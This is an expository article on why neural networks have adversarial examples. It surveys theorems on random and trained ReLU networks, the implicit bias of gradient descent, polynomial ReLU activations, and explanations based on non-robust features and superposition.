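The distance from x to the boundary is the length of x's projection onto the direction of w. In high dimension, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given image, so this projection is short compared with x.

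For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, and the required change is about 0.26% of the image's norm. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the norm is 194 and the change has an l2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is a third of a brightness step per pixel. An l-infinity attacker needs to change each pixel by about 0.4 of a brightness step, a tenth of the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. For deeper networks, the theorems give the same scale, ‖x‖/√d, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture.

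Much smaller changes are rarely enough to change the class. In the linear example, the boundary is ten times closer than usual only if |f| is below 0.1, which happens for 8% of random weights. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) similarly proves that in deep ReLU networks with extremely wide layers, the nearest input in the other class is, with high probability, at least about ‖x‖/√d away, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that a change in a direction chosen without looking at the weights must usually be at least a fixed fraction of ‖x‖ to change the class. Random noise is therefore far less harmful than an attack, even in a random network.

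### The proof in three steps

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, gave a short argument for a network with one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + a_kψ(w_k · x)].

Here ψ is the activation function, each w_j is a random vector like w above, and each a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The argument rests on three facts, which hold with high probability for constants A and C that do not depend on d:

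1. The score has constant size: |f(x)| ≤ A.
2. The gradient is not small: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby: at every point within a distance of 2A/C from x, it differs from ∇f(x) by at most C/3.

The mean of f² gives the typical size of the score. Each weighted sum w_j · x has a standard normal distribution. The cross terms in f² average to zero because the signs a_j are independent, so the mean of f² equals the mean of ψ(X)² for a standard normal X. For ReLU this mean is 1/2, so a typical score has magnitude about √(1/2) ≈ 0.71.

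The gradient is (1/√k) times the sum of the vectors a_jψ′(w_j · x)w_j. By the same cancellation, the gradient's mean squared length is the mean of ψ′(X)². For ReLU, this mean is the average share of active units, which is one half, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71.

The flip now takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose f(x) is positive, and move from x in a straight line against the gradient ∇f(x). Everywhere along the way, the score falls at a rate of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3. After a distance of 2A/C it has fallen by at least

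(2A/C) · (2C/3) = 4A/3,

which is more than A and hence more than f(x), so the sign has changed. If f(x) is negative, the attacker moves the other way.

For a wide ReLU network, A = 1.4 covers about 95% of random weights and C is about 0.7, so a step of length 4 is enough. That is 1% of the norm of the image with 150,528 values. The attack is a single gradient step, much like the fast gradient sign method. Bubeck and colleagues described their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity argument.

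### How the gradient stays steady despite the kinks

The gradient barely changes over a distance of 4, even though a ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, because few units switch. A unit switches only if the step changes its weighted sum by more than the sum's own size. The sums are about 1 in size, and a step of length 4 in a fixed direction changes each of them by only about 4/388, or 0.01, so only units whose sums were already very close to zero can switch.

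A step at right angles to x turns the input by about 0.01 radians. A random unit switches between two inputs with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, which here is 0.33%. In a layer of 10,000 units, about 33 switch, so the step crosses about 33 boundaries between linear regions. These switches change the gradient by only about 8% of its length, because each unit contributes little to it and the contributions have random signs.

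However, an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights and might find one in which unusually many units switch, so the proof has to rule this out for all directions at once. Bubeck and colleagues covered the neighbourhood of x with a very fine grid of points and bounded the change in the gradient at each of them. With a smooth activation function, the gradient changes little between neighbouring grid points, but ReLU units can still switch there, so Bubeck and colleagues proved separately that at most 4d units do. Together, that many units contribute about √(d/k) to the gradient, apart from a logarithmic factor. This contribution is small only if the layer has many more units than the image has values.

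### From narrowing layers to any width

Daniely and Schacham had used a different version of the third step. They considered ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient does not become small near x, rather than that it stays nearly constant. Each inactive unit effectively deletes a column from the next layer's matrix, but a random matrix with far more columns than rows keeps its full range of outputs even after losing a large share of its columns. Close to x, few of the clearly active units switch off, so enough columns remain.

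The gradient may still change direction along the way, so the attacker has to follow it along a curved path called gradient flow, which gradient descent with very small steps approximates. The path is about ‖x‖/√d long, up to logarithmic factors. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the same holds for networks whose layers don't become narrower and for convolutional networks.

Bubeck and colleagues confirmed most of the conjecture about width for networks with one hidden layer. Their result holds for widths from a constant up to nearly exponential in d if the activation function is smooth. For ReLU, the width must be at least of order d(log d)² and below about exp(d^0.24) for the result to apply.

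For ReLU, they also noted that the attacker can step along the sum of all the vectors a_jw_j instead of the gradient at x. The score changes along this direction at a rate of about 0.5, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the step only has to be about 1.4 times as long. Because the sum is the same for every input, this gives a simple model of "universal" perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images.

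In experiments with up to six hidden layers, Bubeck and colleagues looked for the smallest multiple of the gradient that flipped the sign of the network's output. The average multiple stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, as the theory predicts. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, the search succeeded on every input. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search allowed multiples up to 20. For a ReLU network, this means steps of up to about 14, while an input with 50 values has a norm of only about 7.

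*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deep networks whose layers don't narrow. It allows any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. Because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric, the gradient at x has the same distribution as if a coin toss had decided whether each unit is active. Its direction is therefore completely random, and the score of a ReLU network without bias terms is exactly ∇f(x) · x. As in the linear case, the distance to the boundary is the length of the projection of x onto a random direction. The rest of the proof shows that the gradient stays nearly constant through all the layers. In this proof, the constant in front of ‖x‖/√d grows exponentially with depth.

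Extremely deep random networks are an exception. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, each of suitable width, computes an almost constant function of the input's direction, so a small change to the input cannot flip the output's sign. This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. Inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one wide layer and 60° apart after two. After enough layers, all inputs point in nearly the same direction. For the image with 150,528 values, d³ is more than 10¹⁵ layers, so the exception has no practical use. Such a network would also be useless as a classifier, since it puts every input in the same class.

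Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limits on width that had left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust. They kept the depth fixed and assumed only that every layer's width grows without bound as d does, however quickly or slowly.

Montanari and Wu's proof avoids the grid by considering only the line the attacker moves along. The gradient at x depends on the weights only through a few weighted sums, and the rest of the weights are still independent random numbers. They could therefore compute the joint distribution of the score before and after the step. With one hidden layer, a step of s times the gradient moves the score towards zero by about s times the mean of ψ′(X)², or s/2 for ReLU. The result holds even if the gradient changes in every other direction.

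### Convolutional networks

The networks discussed so far are fully connected, so every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), Daniely proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth also have adversarial examples. The result has no upper limit on width. If the activation function is odd, meaning that ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. There can be any number of later layers, with any weights.

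In this proof, Daniely considers all the inputs produced by applying the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position of x. With an odd activation function, reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the score, so half of these inputs belong to each class. In high dimension, if a set contains a fixed share of the rotated inputs, nearly every rotated input is close to some member of that set. The original x is therefore likely to have a close neighbour in the other class. The proof uses neither gradients nor local linearity, and it gives no method of finding that neighbour.

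The guaranteed distance is about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the number of channels, or less for typical inputs. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for raw pixels.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total number of input values, for inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero. They also showed that a single gradient step succeeds with probability at least 0.95. The constants A, C and C/3 in the three-step proof above follow their version. The main difficulty was bounding how far a convolutional layer can stretch a vector, since its large matrix repeats a small number of random weights. They used a Fourier transform to split the matrix into small blocks and bounded each block separately.

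This theorem needs more assumptions. The depth is fixed, and the number of channels may not grow too much from one layer to the next. Every layer, including the input, needs a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. For 224 × 224 positions this logarithm is about 11, so three colour channels are too few unless the unknown constant is small. The activation function must also be twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth variants of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that their theorem holds for ReLU too. The 2025 theorem already shows that random convolutional ReLU networks have adversarial examples, but it is still open whether these always lie as close to the input as with smooth activations, and whether one gradient step finds them.

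### Whether ReLU makes a difference

Montanari and Wu assume only that the activation function is continuous and not constant, and that it has a derivative almost everywhere, which is itself continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU, the sigmoid, and smooth functions such as GELU all qualify. Random networks can therefore have adversarial examples without kinks in the activation function, and kinks mostly make the proofs harder.

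With one wide hidden layer, ReLU doesn't make the distance smaller by a constant factor either. The typical distance to the boundary is ‖x‖/√d multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the mean of ψ(X)² to the mean of ψ′(X)². For ReLU, both means are 1/2, so this square root is 1, the same as for a linear function. For tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, it is 0.92, so the random tanh network is slightly easier to fool than the random ReLU network.

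The sigmoid's factor is much higher, at 2.6, because its outputs average 0.5 instead of zero. This adds a random constant to the score that is nearly the same for all inputs. When the constant is large, the network puts most inputs in one class, and the boundary is farther away. Subtracting 0.5 from every unit's output lowers the factor to 0.98. In this setting, ReLU is no more exposed than the S-shaped functions it replaced.

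These factors assume weighted sums of about 1 in size. The scale makes no difference to ReLU, because doubling the input doubles the output, but it can matter a lot for other functions. Montanari and Wu give the example of max(0, z − 1). If all the weighted sums are much smaller than 1, every unit outputs zero, and small changes to the input have no effect.

### What random weights leave out

The theorems hold for sufficiently large d, which can mean far more inputs than any real image has. For ReLU, the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues sets both a lower and an upper limit on the width. If all unknown constants are set to 1, no width satisfies both limits until the network has about 2.4 million inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the input and the hidden layer each to have a width of at least the 240th power of a logarithm. For our image,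 that is more than 10²⁵⁸. The experiments suggest that the effect appears in much smaller networks, so these numbers probably come from the methods of proof.

A more serious limit is that trained networks are not random. The projection of x onto the gradient is small because random weights are independent of x. Training is meant to change this by raising the scores of real images in their correct classes, which could align the gradient with x and push the decision boundary farther away. The gradient may also be far less steady after training, as measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour on which their proof depends.

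In the few experiments that compare trained and random networks, training did not move the decision boundary farther from the inputs. De Palma and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary was about the same in networks trained on MNIST as in random ones, while training on CIFAR-10 reduced it by a factor of about three. Daniely and Schacham trained ReLU networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the digits so that ‖x‖ = √d, and gradient descent found adversarial examples for most digits at a distance of a few units.

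In lazy training, a very wide network fits its data while its weights barely move from their random start. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that a single gradient step on the input still finds adversarial examples for such networks. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) reports that large random initial weights make networks in this regime more fragile. Ordinary training can move the weights much further, and its effect on robustness then depends on which solution it reaches.

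## How gradient descent leads ReLU networks to fragile solutions

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, and some resist small perturbations much better than others. The training algorithm determines which one the network reaches. Researchers call the algorithm's tendency to favor certain kinds of solutions its implicit bias. They first studied this bias to explain why trained networks do well on new images. Since 2022 they have also proved that, for some kinds of data, it leads ReLU networks to fragile solutions even though robust ones exist.

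### The margin theorem

Most of the proofs concern a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁ · x + b₁) + … + a_k max(0, w_k · x + b_k),

and two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A point is on the correct side of the boundary if y·f(x) is positive. The loss for each training point is either e^(−y·f(x)) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is the cross-entropy for two classes. The proofs replace gradient descent on the weights with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps.

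Let θ be the list of all this network's weights and constants. Multiplying θ by a positive number α multiplies the score by α², a property called homogeneity. Rescaling the score this way doesn't move the decision boundary, so only the direction of θ matters for robustness.

Once the network classifies every training point correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further, so θ grows without bound. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out which direction it takes. If the loss ever falls low enough to guarantee that every training point is correct, the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of this problem:

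minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point xᵢ.

Keeping all scores at 1 or more with the shortest possible θ is the same as making the smallest score as large as possible for a given length of θ. That smallest score is the margin. A stationary point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions that a best solution must satisfy, but it need not be the best solution, even locally. For the network above, the conditions include

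w_j = a_j · (λ₁y₁s₁ⱼx₁ + λ₂y₂s₂ⱼx₂ + …).

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is active on xᵢ and 0 if it is inactive. At the kink, it can be any value from 0 to 1. Each λᵢ is nonnegative, and is zero unless yᵢ·f(xᵢ) = 1. Every weight vector is therefore a combination of the training points on the margin.

### Why a large margin can leave the boundary close

For a linear classifier, whose slope is the length of its weight vector, the largest margin also gives the largest distance to the boundary. This no longer holds for a ReLU network, for two reasons. First, the length of θ adds up the squared weights of each unit separately, while the slope at x comes from the sum of the vectors a_jw_j over the active units. Thousands of units with small weights add little to the length of θ but can together produce a steep slope. Second, the constants b_j count towards the length of θ, although they don't add to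 the slope. A robust network may need large negative constants to keep most units switched off, and the margin problem penalises them.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example that shows how large the effect can be. It has d training points, half positive and half negative, and the i-th point has the value √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Two networks, each with one unit per training point and a_j = y_j, give every point a score of exactly +1 or −1. The table compares them for d = 10,000, where every training point has norm 100. To compare the lengths of θ fairly, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled to make θ as short as possible without changing the function.

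| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| w_j | 2x_j/d | x_j/d |
| b_j | −1 | 0 |
| Squared length of θ | 20,004 | 200 |
| l2 distance from each training point to the boundary | at least 50 | 1.41 |

In the first network, only one unit is active at each training point, and the others have a weighted sum of −1. A change to the input shorter than 50 cannot switch on any of these inactive units. In the second network, the other 9,999 units have a weighted sum of exactly 0, the threshold for switching on. An attacker who starts at a positive point and adds a small multiple of every negative point switches on 5,000 negative units at once. Each unit adds almost nothing to the output, but the contributions add up, as tiny pixel changes do in a linear function. The second network is about 35 times easier to fool, although its margin is much better.

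### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues proved that this is more than a contrived example. Their main theorem assumes that

- all training points have norm √d
- each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data
- the number m of training points is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different points.

The last condition requires the points to be few enough and nearly orthogonal. If they are exactly orthogonal and d = 10,000, it allows 3,333 points. Random points have larger inner products, so it allows only about √d of them, ignoring logarithmic factors.

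A robust network exists for such data. Like the first network in the table, it gives each training point its own unit, and fooling it takes a change proportional to √d. But a change of order √(d/m) is enough to fool the network at every KKT point of the margin problem. For orthogonal points with m proportional to d, the size of this change stays constant as d grows.

The change is a multiple of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over all training points, which the attacker subtracts from positive points and adds to negative ones. Given the formula for w_j and the near-orthogonality of the training points, the inner product of w_j with this sum has the same sign as a_j. Subtracting the sum from a positive point therefore lowers the weighted sum of every positive unit and raises that of every negative unit. If a negative unit is inactive at first, the first part of the change only lifts it to its kink, and the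 rest adds to its output. The negative units must respond strongly because they also have to bring the negative training points down to a score of −1. Vardi and colleagues showed that the score of the positive point falls from 1 to −1 or lower.

The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a small enough loss. The same change fools the network on every training point, so it is a universal perturbation. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it also transfers to every network of this kind that gradient flow might reach. The linear explanation attributed transfer to networks learning similar functions, and the theorem proves that similarity for these networks.

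The theorem covers only training points, and only in small datasets. Vardi and colleagues also experimented with much larger datasets of random points and random labels, using up to d^1.5 points for d up to 1,000, or about 31,600 points. At least 92% of the points lay within 10% of the margin, and a single change much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, to come close to the theoretical limit, they raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, a level nobody trains an image classifier to reach.

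### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters. Each of K clusters has a centre of norm √d and belongs to one class. Each data point is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. Now only the centres have to be nearly orthogonal, and there can be far more training points than input dimensions.

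Under these assumptions, a training set with at least K·ln²(d) points is enough for gradient flow to reach a network that classifies nearly all new points correctly. This holds even if the network has many more weights than there are training points. A robust network also exists, with one unit per cluster, each with weights 4/d times the cluster's centre and a constant of −2. For nearly all points, fooling this network takes a change longer than √d/8. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/K) fools the network that gradient flow reaches on nearly all new points, and again the same change works across inputs and networks.

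The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier whose weight vector is 1/d times the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. On a typical point, its score has a magnitude of about 1. The weight vector combines K nearly orthogonal directions and has a length of about √(K/d), so the point is only about √(d/K) from the boundary. A ReLU network can be more robust by responding, near each point, to the direction of just one cluster. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU network instead responds to the directions of all K clusters, much like the linear classifier.

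A classifier can be accurate on such clusters without being this fragile. If the noise is small, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is also accurate, and fooling it takes a change proportional to √d.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 1 and the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal, each input must have about 1.4 million values for the theorem to cover even two clusters. If σ = 1/√d, where d is the number of values per input, the theorem allows up to 309 clusters of images with 150,528 values each. But each cluster then has a radius of about 1 around a centre of norm 388, so the images in it are nearly identical.

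### Learning averages instead of subclasses

The margin theorem shows that trained networks are fragile without saying what function they compute. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed an answer for networks whose weights start very small. Their data have K subclasses with orthogonal centres μ₁, …, μ_K, now scaled to length 1. The first K₁ subclasses form the positive class and the other K₂ the negative class. They conjectured that a ReLU network trained to tell the two classes apart learns only the average direction of each class. Up to a constant factor, it then computes

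F(x) = max(0, sum of μ_k · x over the positive subclasses) − max(0, sum of μ_k · x over the negative subclasses).

The distance to the boundary follows in a few lines. At the centre of a positive subclass, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0, so F = 1. Let the attacker lower μ_k · x by r/√K for every positive subclass and raise it by r/√K for every negative one. The centres are orthogonal, so this change has l2 length r. The first sum falls by K₁r/√K and the second rises by K₂r/√K, and since K₁ + K₂ = K,

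F = 1 − r√K.

The score reaches zero at r = 1/√K. No shorter change can bring the score to zero, because the slope of F never exceeds √K. For K = 100, the critical radius is 0.10.

Learning each subclass separately isn't enough to prevent this. The second network in the earlier table has a unit for every training point, and its many weak responses still add up. Min and Vidal therefore changed the activation function as well. In their polynomial ReLU, a unit with weights w outputs

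max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

When p = 1, this activation is ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. The unit therefore responds almost as a ReLU would to inputs in the direction of w, and very weakly to others. A network that learns each subclass with this activation computes the sum of max(0, μ_k · x)^p over the positive subclasses minus the same sum over the negative ones.

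Suppose K = 100, with 50 subclasses in each class, and p = 3. The attack of length 0.10, which was enough to bring F to zero, moves each μ_k · x by 0.01. The correct subclass still contributes 0.99³, or about 0.97, while the 50 negative subclasses together contribute 50 × 0.01³, or 0.00005. Spreading the attack over many directions no longer works. The attacker has to move towards the centre of a single negative subclass, and the boundary lies halfway there. Two centres are √2 apart, so the critical radius is √2/2, or about 0.71, regardless of K, which is the largest radius any classifier could have around both centres.

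While the weights are still tiny, each unit mainly rotates, and it grows only later. This early rotation can lead training to favour one solution or the other. With ordinary ReLU, all the subclass centres on which a unit is active pull equally on its direction, so a positive unit is drawn towards the average of the positive centres. With power p, each centre's pull is proportional to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between that centre and the unit's weights, so the nearest centre dominates.

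### What is proved and what is conjectured

Min and Vidal proved that the two formulas have these critical radii, apart from a small allowance for noise, and that both classify clean data well when the noise is low enough. They only conjectured that gradient flow reaches them, with p = 1 leading to F and powers from 3 up to some unknown limit leading to the other formula. In support, they proved a result for the early phase of training on the exact centres without noise. Under ordinary ReLU, a positive unit close to the average direction stays close. With p ≥ 3, a positive unit that starts outside a small neighbourhood of the average cannot enter it during that phase. In a simulation with ten subclasses and 1,000 input values, the units that contributed most to the output aligned with the two class averages for p = 1 and with the ten individual centres for p = 3.

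*Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a proof for ordinary ReLU in a similar setting, with orthogonal centres of norm √d, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and roughly equal numbers of positive and negative clusters. It shows that gradient descent makes each unit's weights an average of cluster centres, and that an attack against this average fools the network. The paper also offers a remedy that keeps ReLU. If the training labels name the cluster instead of just the class, the network can learn the individual centres, and one can build a robust two-class classifier from it.

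The robust half now has a proof too. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal proved this in 2025 for mixtures of Gaussians with orthonormal centres, where gradient flow on a polynomial ReLU network finds a classifier whose robust radius does not shrink as the number of subclasses grows.

### Polynomial ReLU on real images

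Real images don't have orthogonal subclasses, so Min and Vidal also tested the activation function on MNIST. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units to recognise the ten digits, using ordinary starting weights and 50 passes through the data. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Attack budget | ReLU | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
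| l-infinity, 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| l2, 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| l2, 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

Robust accuracy also rose with p when the task was to tell even digits from odd ones, which resembles the theory more closely because each digit is a natural subclass. In a third experiment, Min and Vidal arbitrarily sorted the 256 object classes of Caltech256, a collection of photographs, into ten groups. A large network trained on ImageNet extracted features from the photographs, and polynomial ReLU networks classified the features. Clean and robust accuracy both increased with p.

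These gains are large for a change that barely reduces clean accuracy, but the l-infinity limits are well below the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and the best network in the table loses a third of its accuracy at 0.1. Part of the gain could also come from gradient masking, because the attack that Min and Vidal describe follows gradients, and high powers make the slopes of weakly active units almost vanish. Testing with a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would help to rule this out. The units in the parity experiment also did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not exactly describe what protects these networks.

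Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that the activation function itself matters. With the same data, number of layers and training method, changing p alone moves the critical radius in the theory from 0.10 to 0.71 for 100 subclasses. The choice of activation function hardly affected the distance to the boundary in random networks, but it can after training because it influences which solution the weights reach. However, the comparison doesn't show that ReLU is worse than the sigmoid or smooth activation functions. The linear classifier of Frei and colleagues also averages its clusters, and the problem with ReLU here is that it doesn't prevent the network from doing the same.

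### Directions that the data never use

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) identifies another way training leaves a network exposed. It assumes that all the training images lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, as in MNIST, where some pixels near the edge are black in every digit. The network has one hidden layer, standard random starting weights and no constants b, and only its first layer is trained.

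Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's weights by a combination of training images, so it never alters the part of the weights at right angles to the subspace containing those images. That part keeps its random starting values, so in those directions the trained network has the same weaknesses as a random network.

If half the units are active on an image and the subspace is small compared with the number of pixels, the slope in the unused directions has a length of roughly 0.71, the same as in a wide random ReLU network. For a score of 5 (99.3% confidence), a change of length about 7 at right angles to the data is then enough to reach the boundary. For an image with 150,528 values and a norm of 388, that is less than 2% of the norm. This is Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary in a nonlinear network, but here the tilt comes from the starting weights and doesn't require overfitting.

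The paper gives two remedies that act on the leftover weights. Smaller starting weights reduce the unwanted slope proportionally. An l2 penalty shrinks all the weights at every step, while training on the images restores only the part that lies in the data subspace. Both remedies protect against changes perpendicular to that subspace, but an attacker can still use directions within it.

### How long the limit takes

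According to the margin theorem, the leftover weights should become negligible eventually, because at a KKT point every weight vector is a combination of training points. But "eventually" can be very late. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied the smallest interesting case, a network with one input and two units,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

with one negative training point at −1 and one positive at 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. Here the implicit bias is helpful, and both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to this boundary. With gradient descent, however, the gap between the actual and the best distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps, for almost all starting weights.

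The boundary converges slowly because the gradient of the exponential loss shrinks as the scores grow. After each unit has specialised on one training point, the boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the shrinking gradient makes the denominator grow only like ln(t). In 2,368 of 10,000 simulated runs, the network learned to classify both points. According to theory, the final numerator is 1 or more in about 10% of such runs. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, bringing the boundary to within 0.01 of its best position would take roughly 10⁴⁴ steps.

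Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is fair if the aim is the exact optimum. After a million steps in the same example, though, the boundary is within about 0.1 of the best position, so the network has about 90% of the best possible robustness. Slow convergence matters more for interpreting the other theorems, because the fragile networks of Vardi and Frei and their colleagues are also limits of endless training, and the margin theorem doesn't establish how close a network is to its limit when training stops.

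### From two layers to real classifiers

The margin theorem applies to deeper homogeneous ReLU networks, but the proofs of fragility cover only networks with one hidden layer. Vardi and colleagues left the question open for deeper networks. None of the fragility proofs covers convolutional layers or photographs.

Another reason for caution is that averaging over subclasses probably accounts for only part of the fragility of trained ReLU networks, though it may well contribute. In the clustered setting, fooling the network takes a change of about 1/√K of the input's norm. A CIFAR-10 picture with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has a norm of 27.7, so the usual l2 budget of 0.5 is 1.8% of it. A radius that small would require about 3,000 orthogonal subclasses, as many as the picture has pixel values. If subtracting the average image halves the norm, the number is still about 770. CIFAR-10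 has ten classes, and although each surely contains many kinds of picture, hundreds of mutually orthogonal kinds seem unlikely.

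## Causes of adversarial examples that do not depend on ReLU

Three explanations of adversarial examples do not involve the activation function. They attribute the weakness to fragile patterns in the images, to networks that store more features than they have room for, or to networks with too few parameters for their data. These explanations can be compared with one based on ReLU by considering what each predicts would happen if ReLU were replaced with another activation function while the data, network size and training stayed the same.

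| Explanation | Source of the weakness | Expected effect of replacing ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Patterns in the images that predict the class but that tiny changes can reverse | None, if the new network learns the same patterns |
| Superposition | Features that overlap because the network has more of them than dimensions | Little, unless the new function blocks weak signals |
| Law of robustness | Too few parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly | None, for the same number of parameters |

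If ReLU itself were the main cause, the new network would be much harder to fool.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial changes exploit real regularities in the images. The paper calls a feature useful if it helps predict the class, and non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse it. Training rewards accuracy, so a network learns useful features whether or not people can see them.

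An artificial example shows how a feature can be both predictive and easy to attack. Each picture has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. In one class, each value is on average one brightness step above mid-grey, and in the other class one step below, with independent noise of 25 steps. A guess based on a single value is right 51.6% of the time, but a guess based on the sum of all the values is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every value two steps toward the other class, a quarter of the change usually allowed in CIFAR-10 attacks, makes one class look like the other and cuts accuracy to 1.3%. No classifier does better than the sum on the clean pictures, so any network that reaches the best clean accuracy is this fragile, whatever its activation function.

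To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. When the target classes were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

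In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so every picture of a dog had the label "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like would classify real pictures of dogs as frogs. Accuracy on real pictures was still 43.7%, so the slight changes must have contained features that help to classify them.

This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks learn the same features from the same data. But the experiment used ResNets, a family of convolutional networks with ReLU units. The argument implies that other activation functions would make no difference, but the experiment did not test this.

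The main criticism is that some adversarial examples do not contain non-robust features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify normal pictures. These examples exploit accidental properties of one network. The mislabelling experiment therefore shows that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, but not that they are the only cause.

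### More features than dimensions

Another objection is that a feature may be fragile only because of the way a network stores it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) develops this idea. A layer with m outputs represents an image as a point in m-dimensional space, and networks often represent a feature as a direction in that space. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a layer that stores more than m features this way must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers, so some of its class directions must overlap.

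If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, a network that reads off feature j gets

a_j + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · v_j) over all other features i.

The added sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can combine features in ways that never occur in real images.

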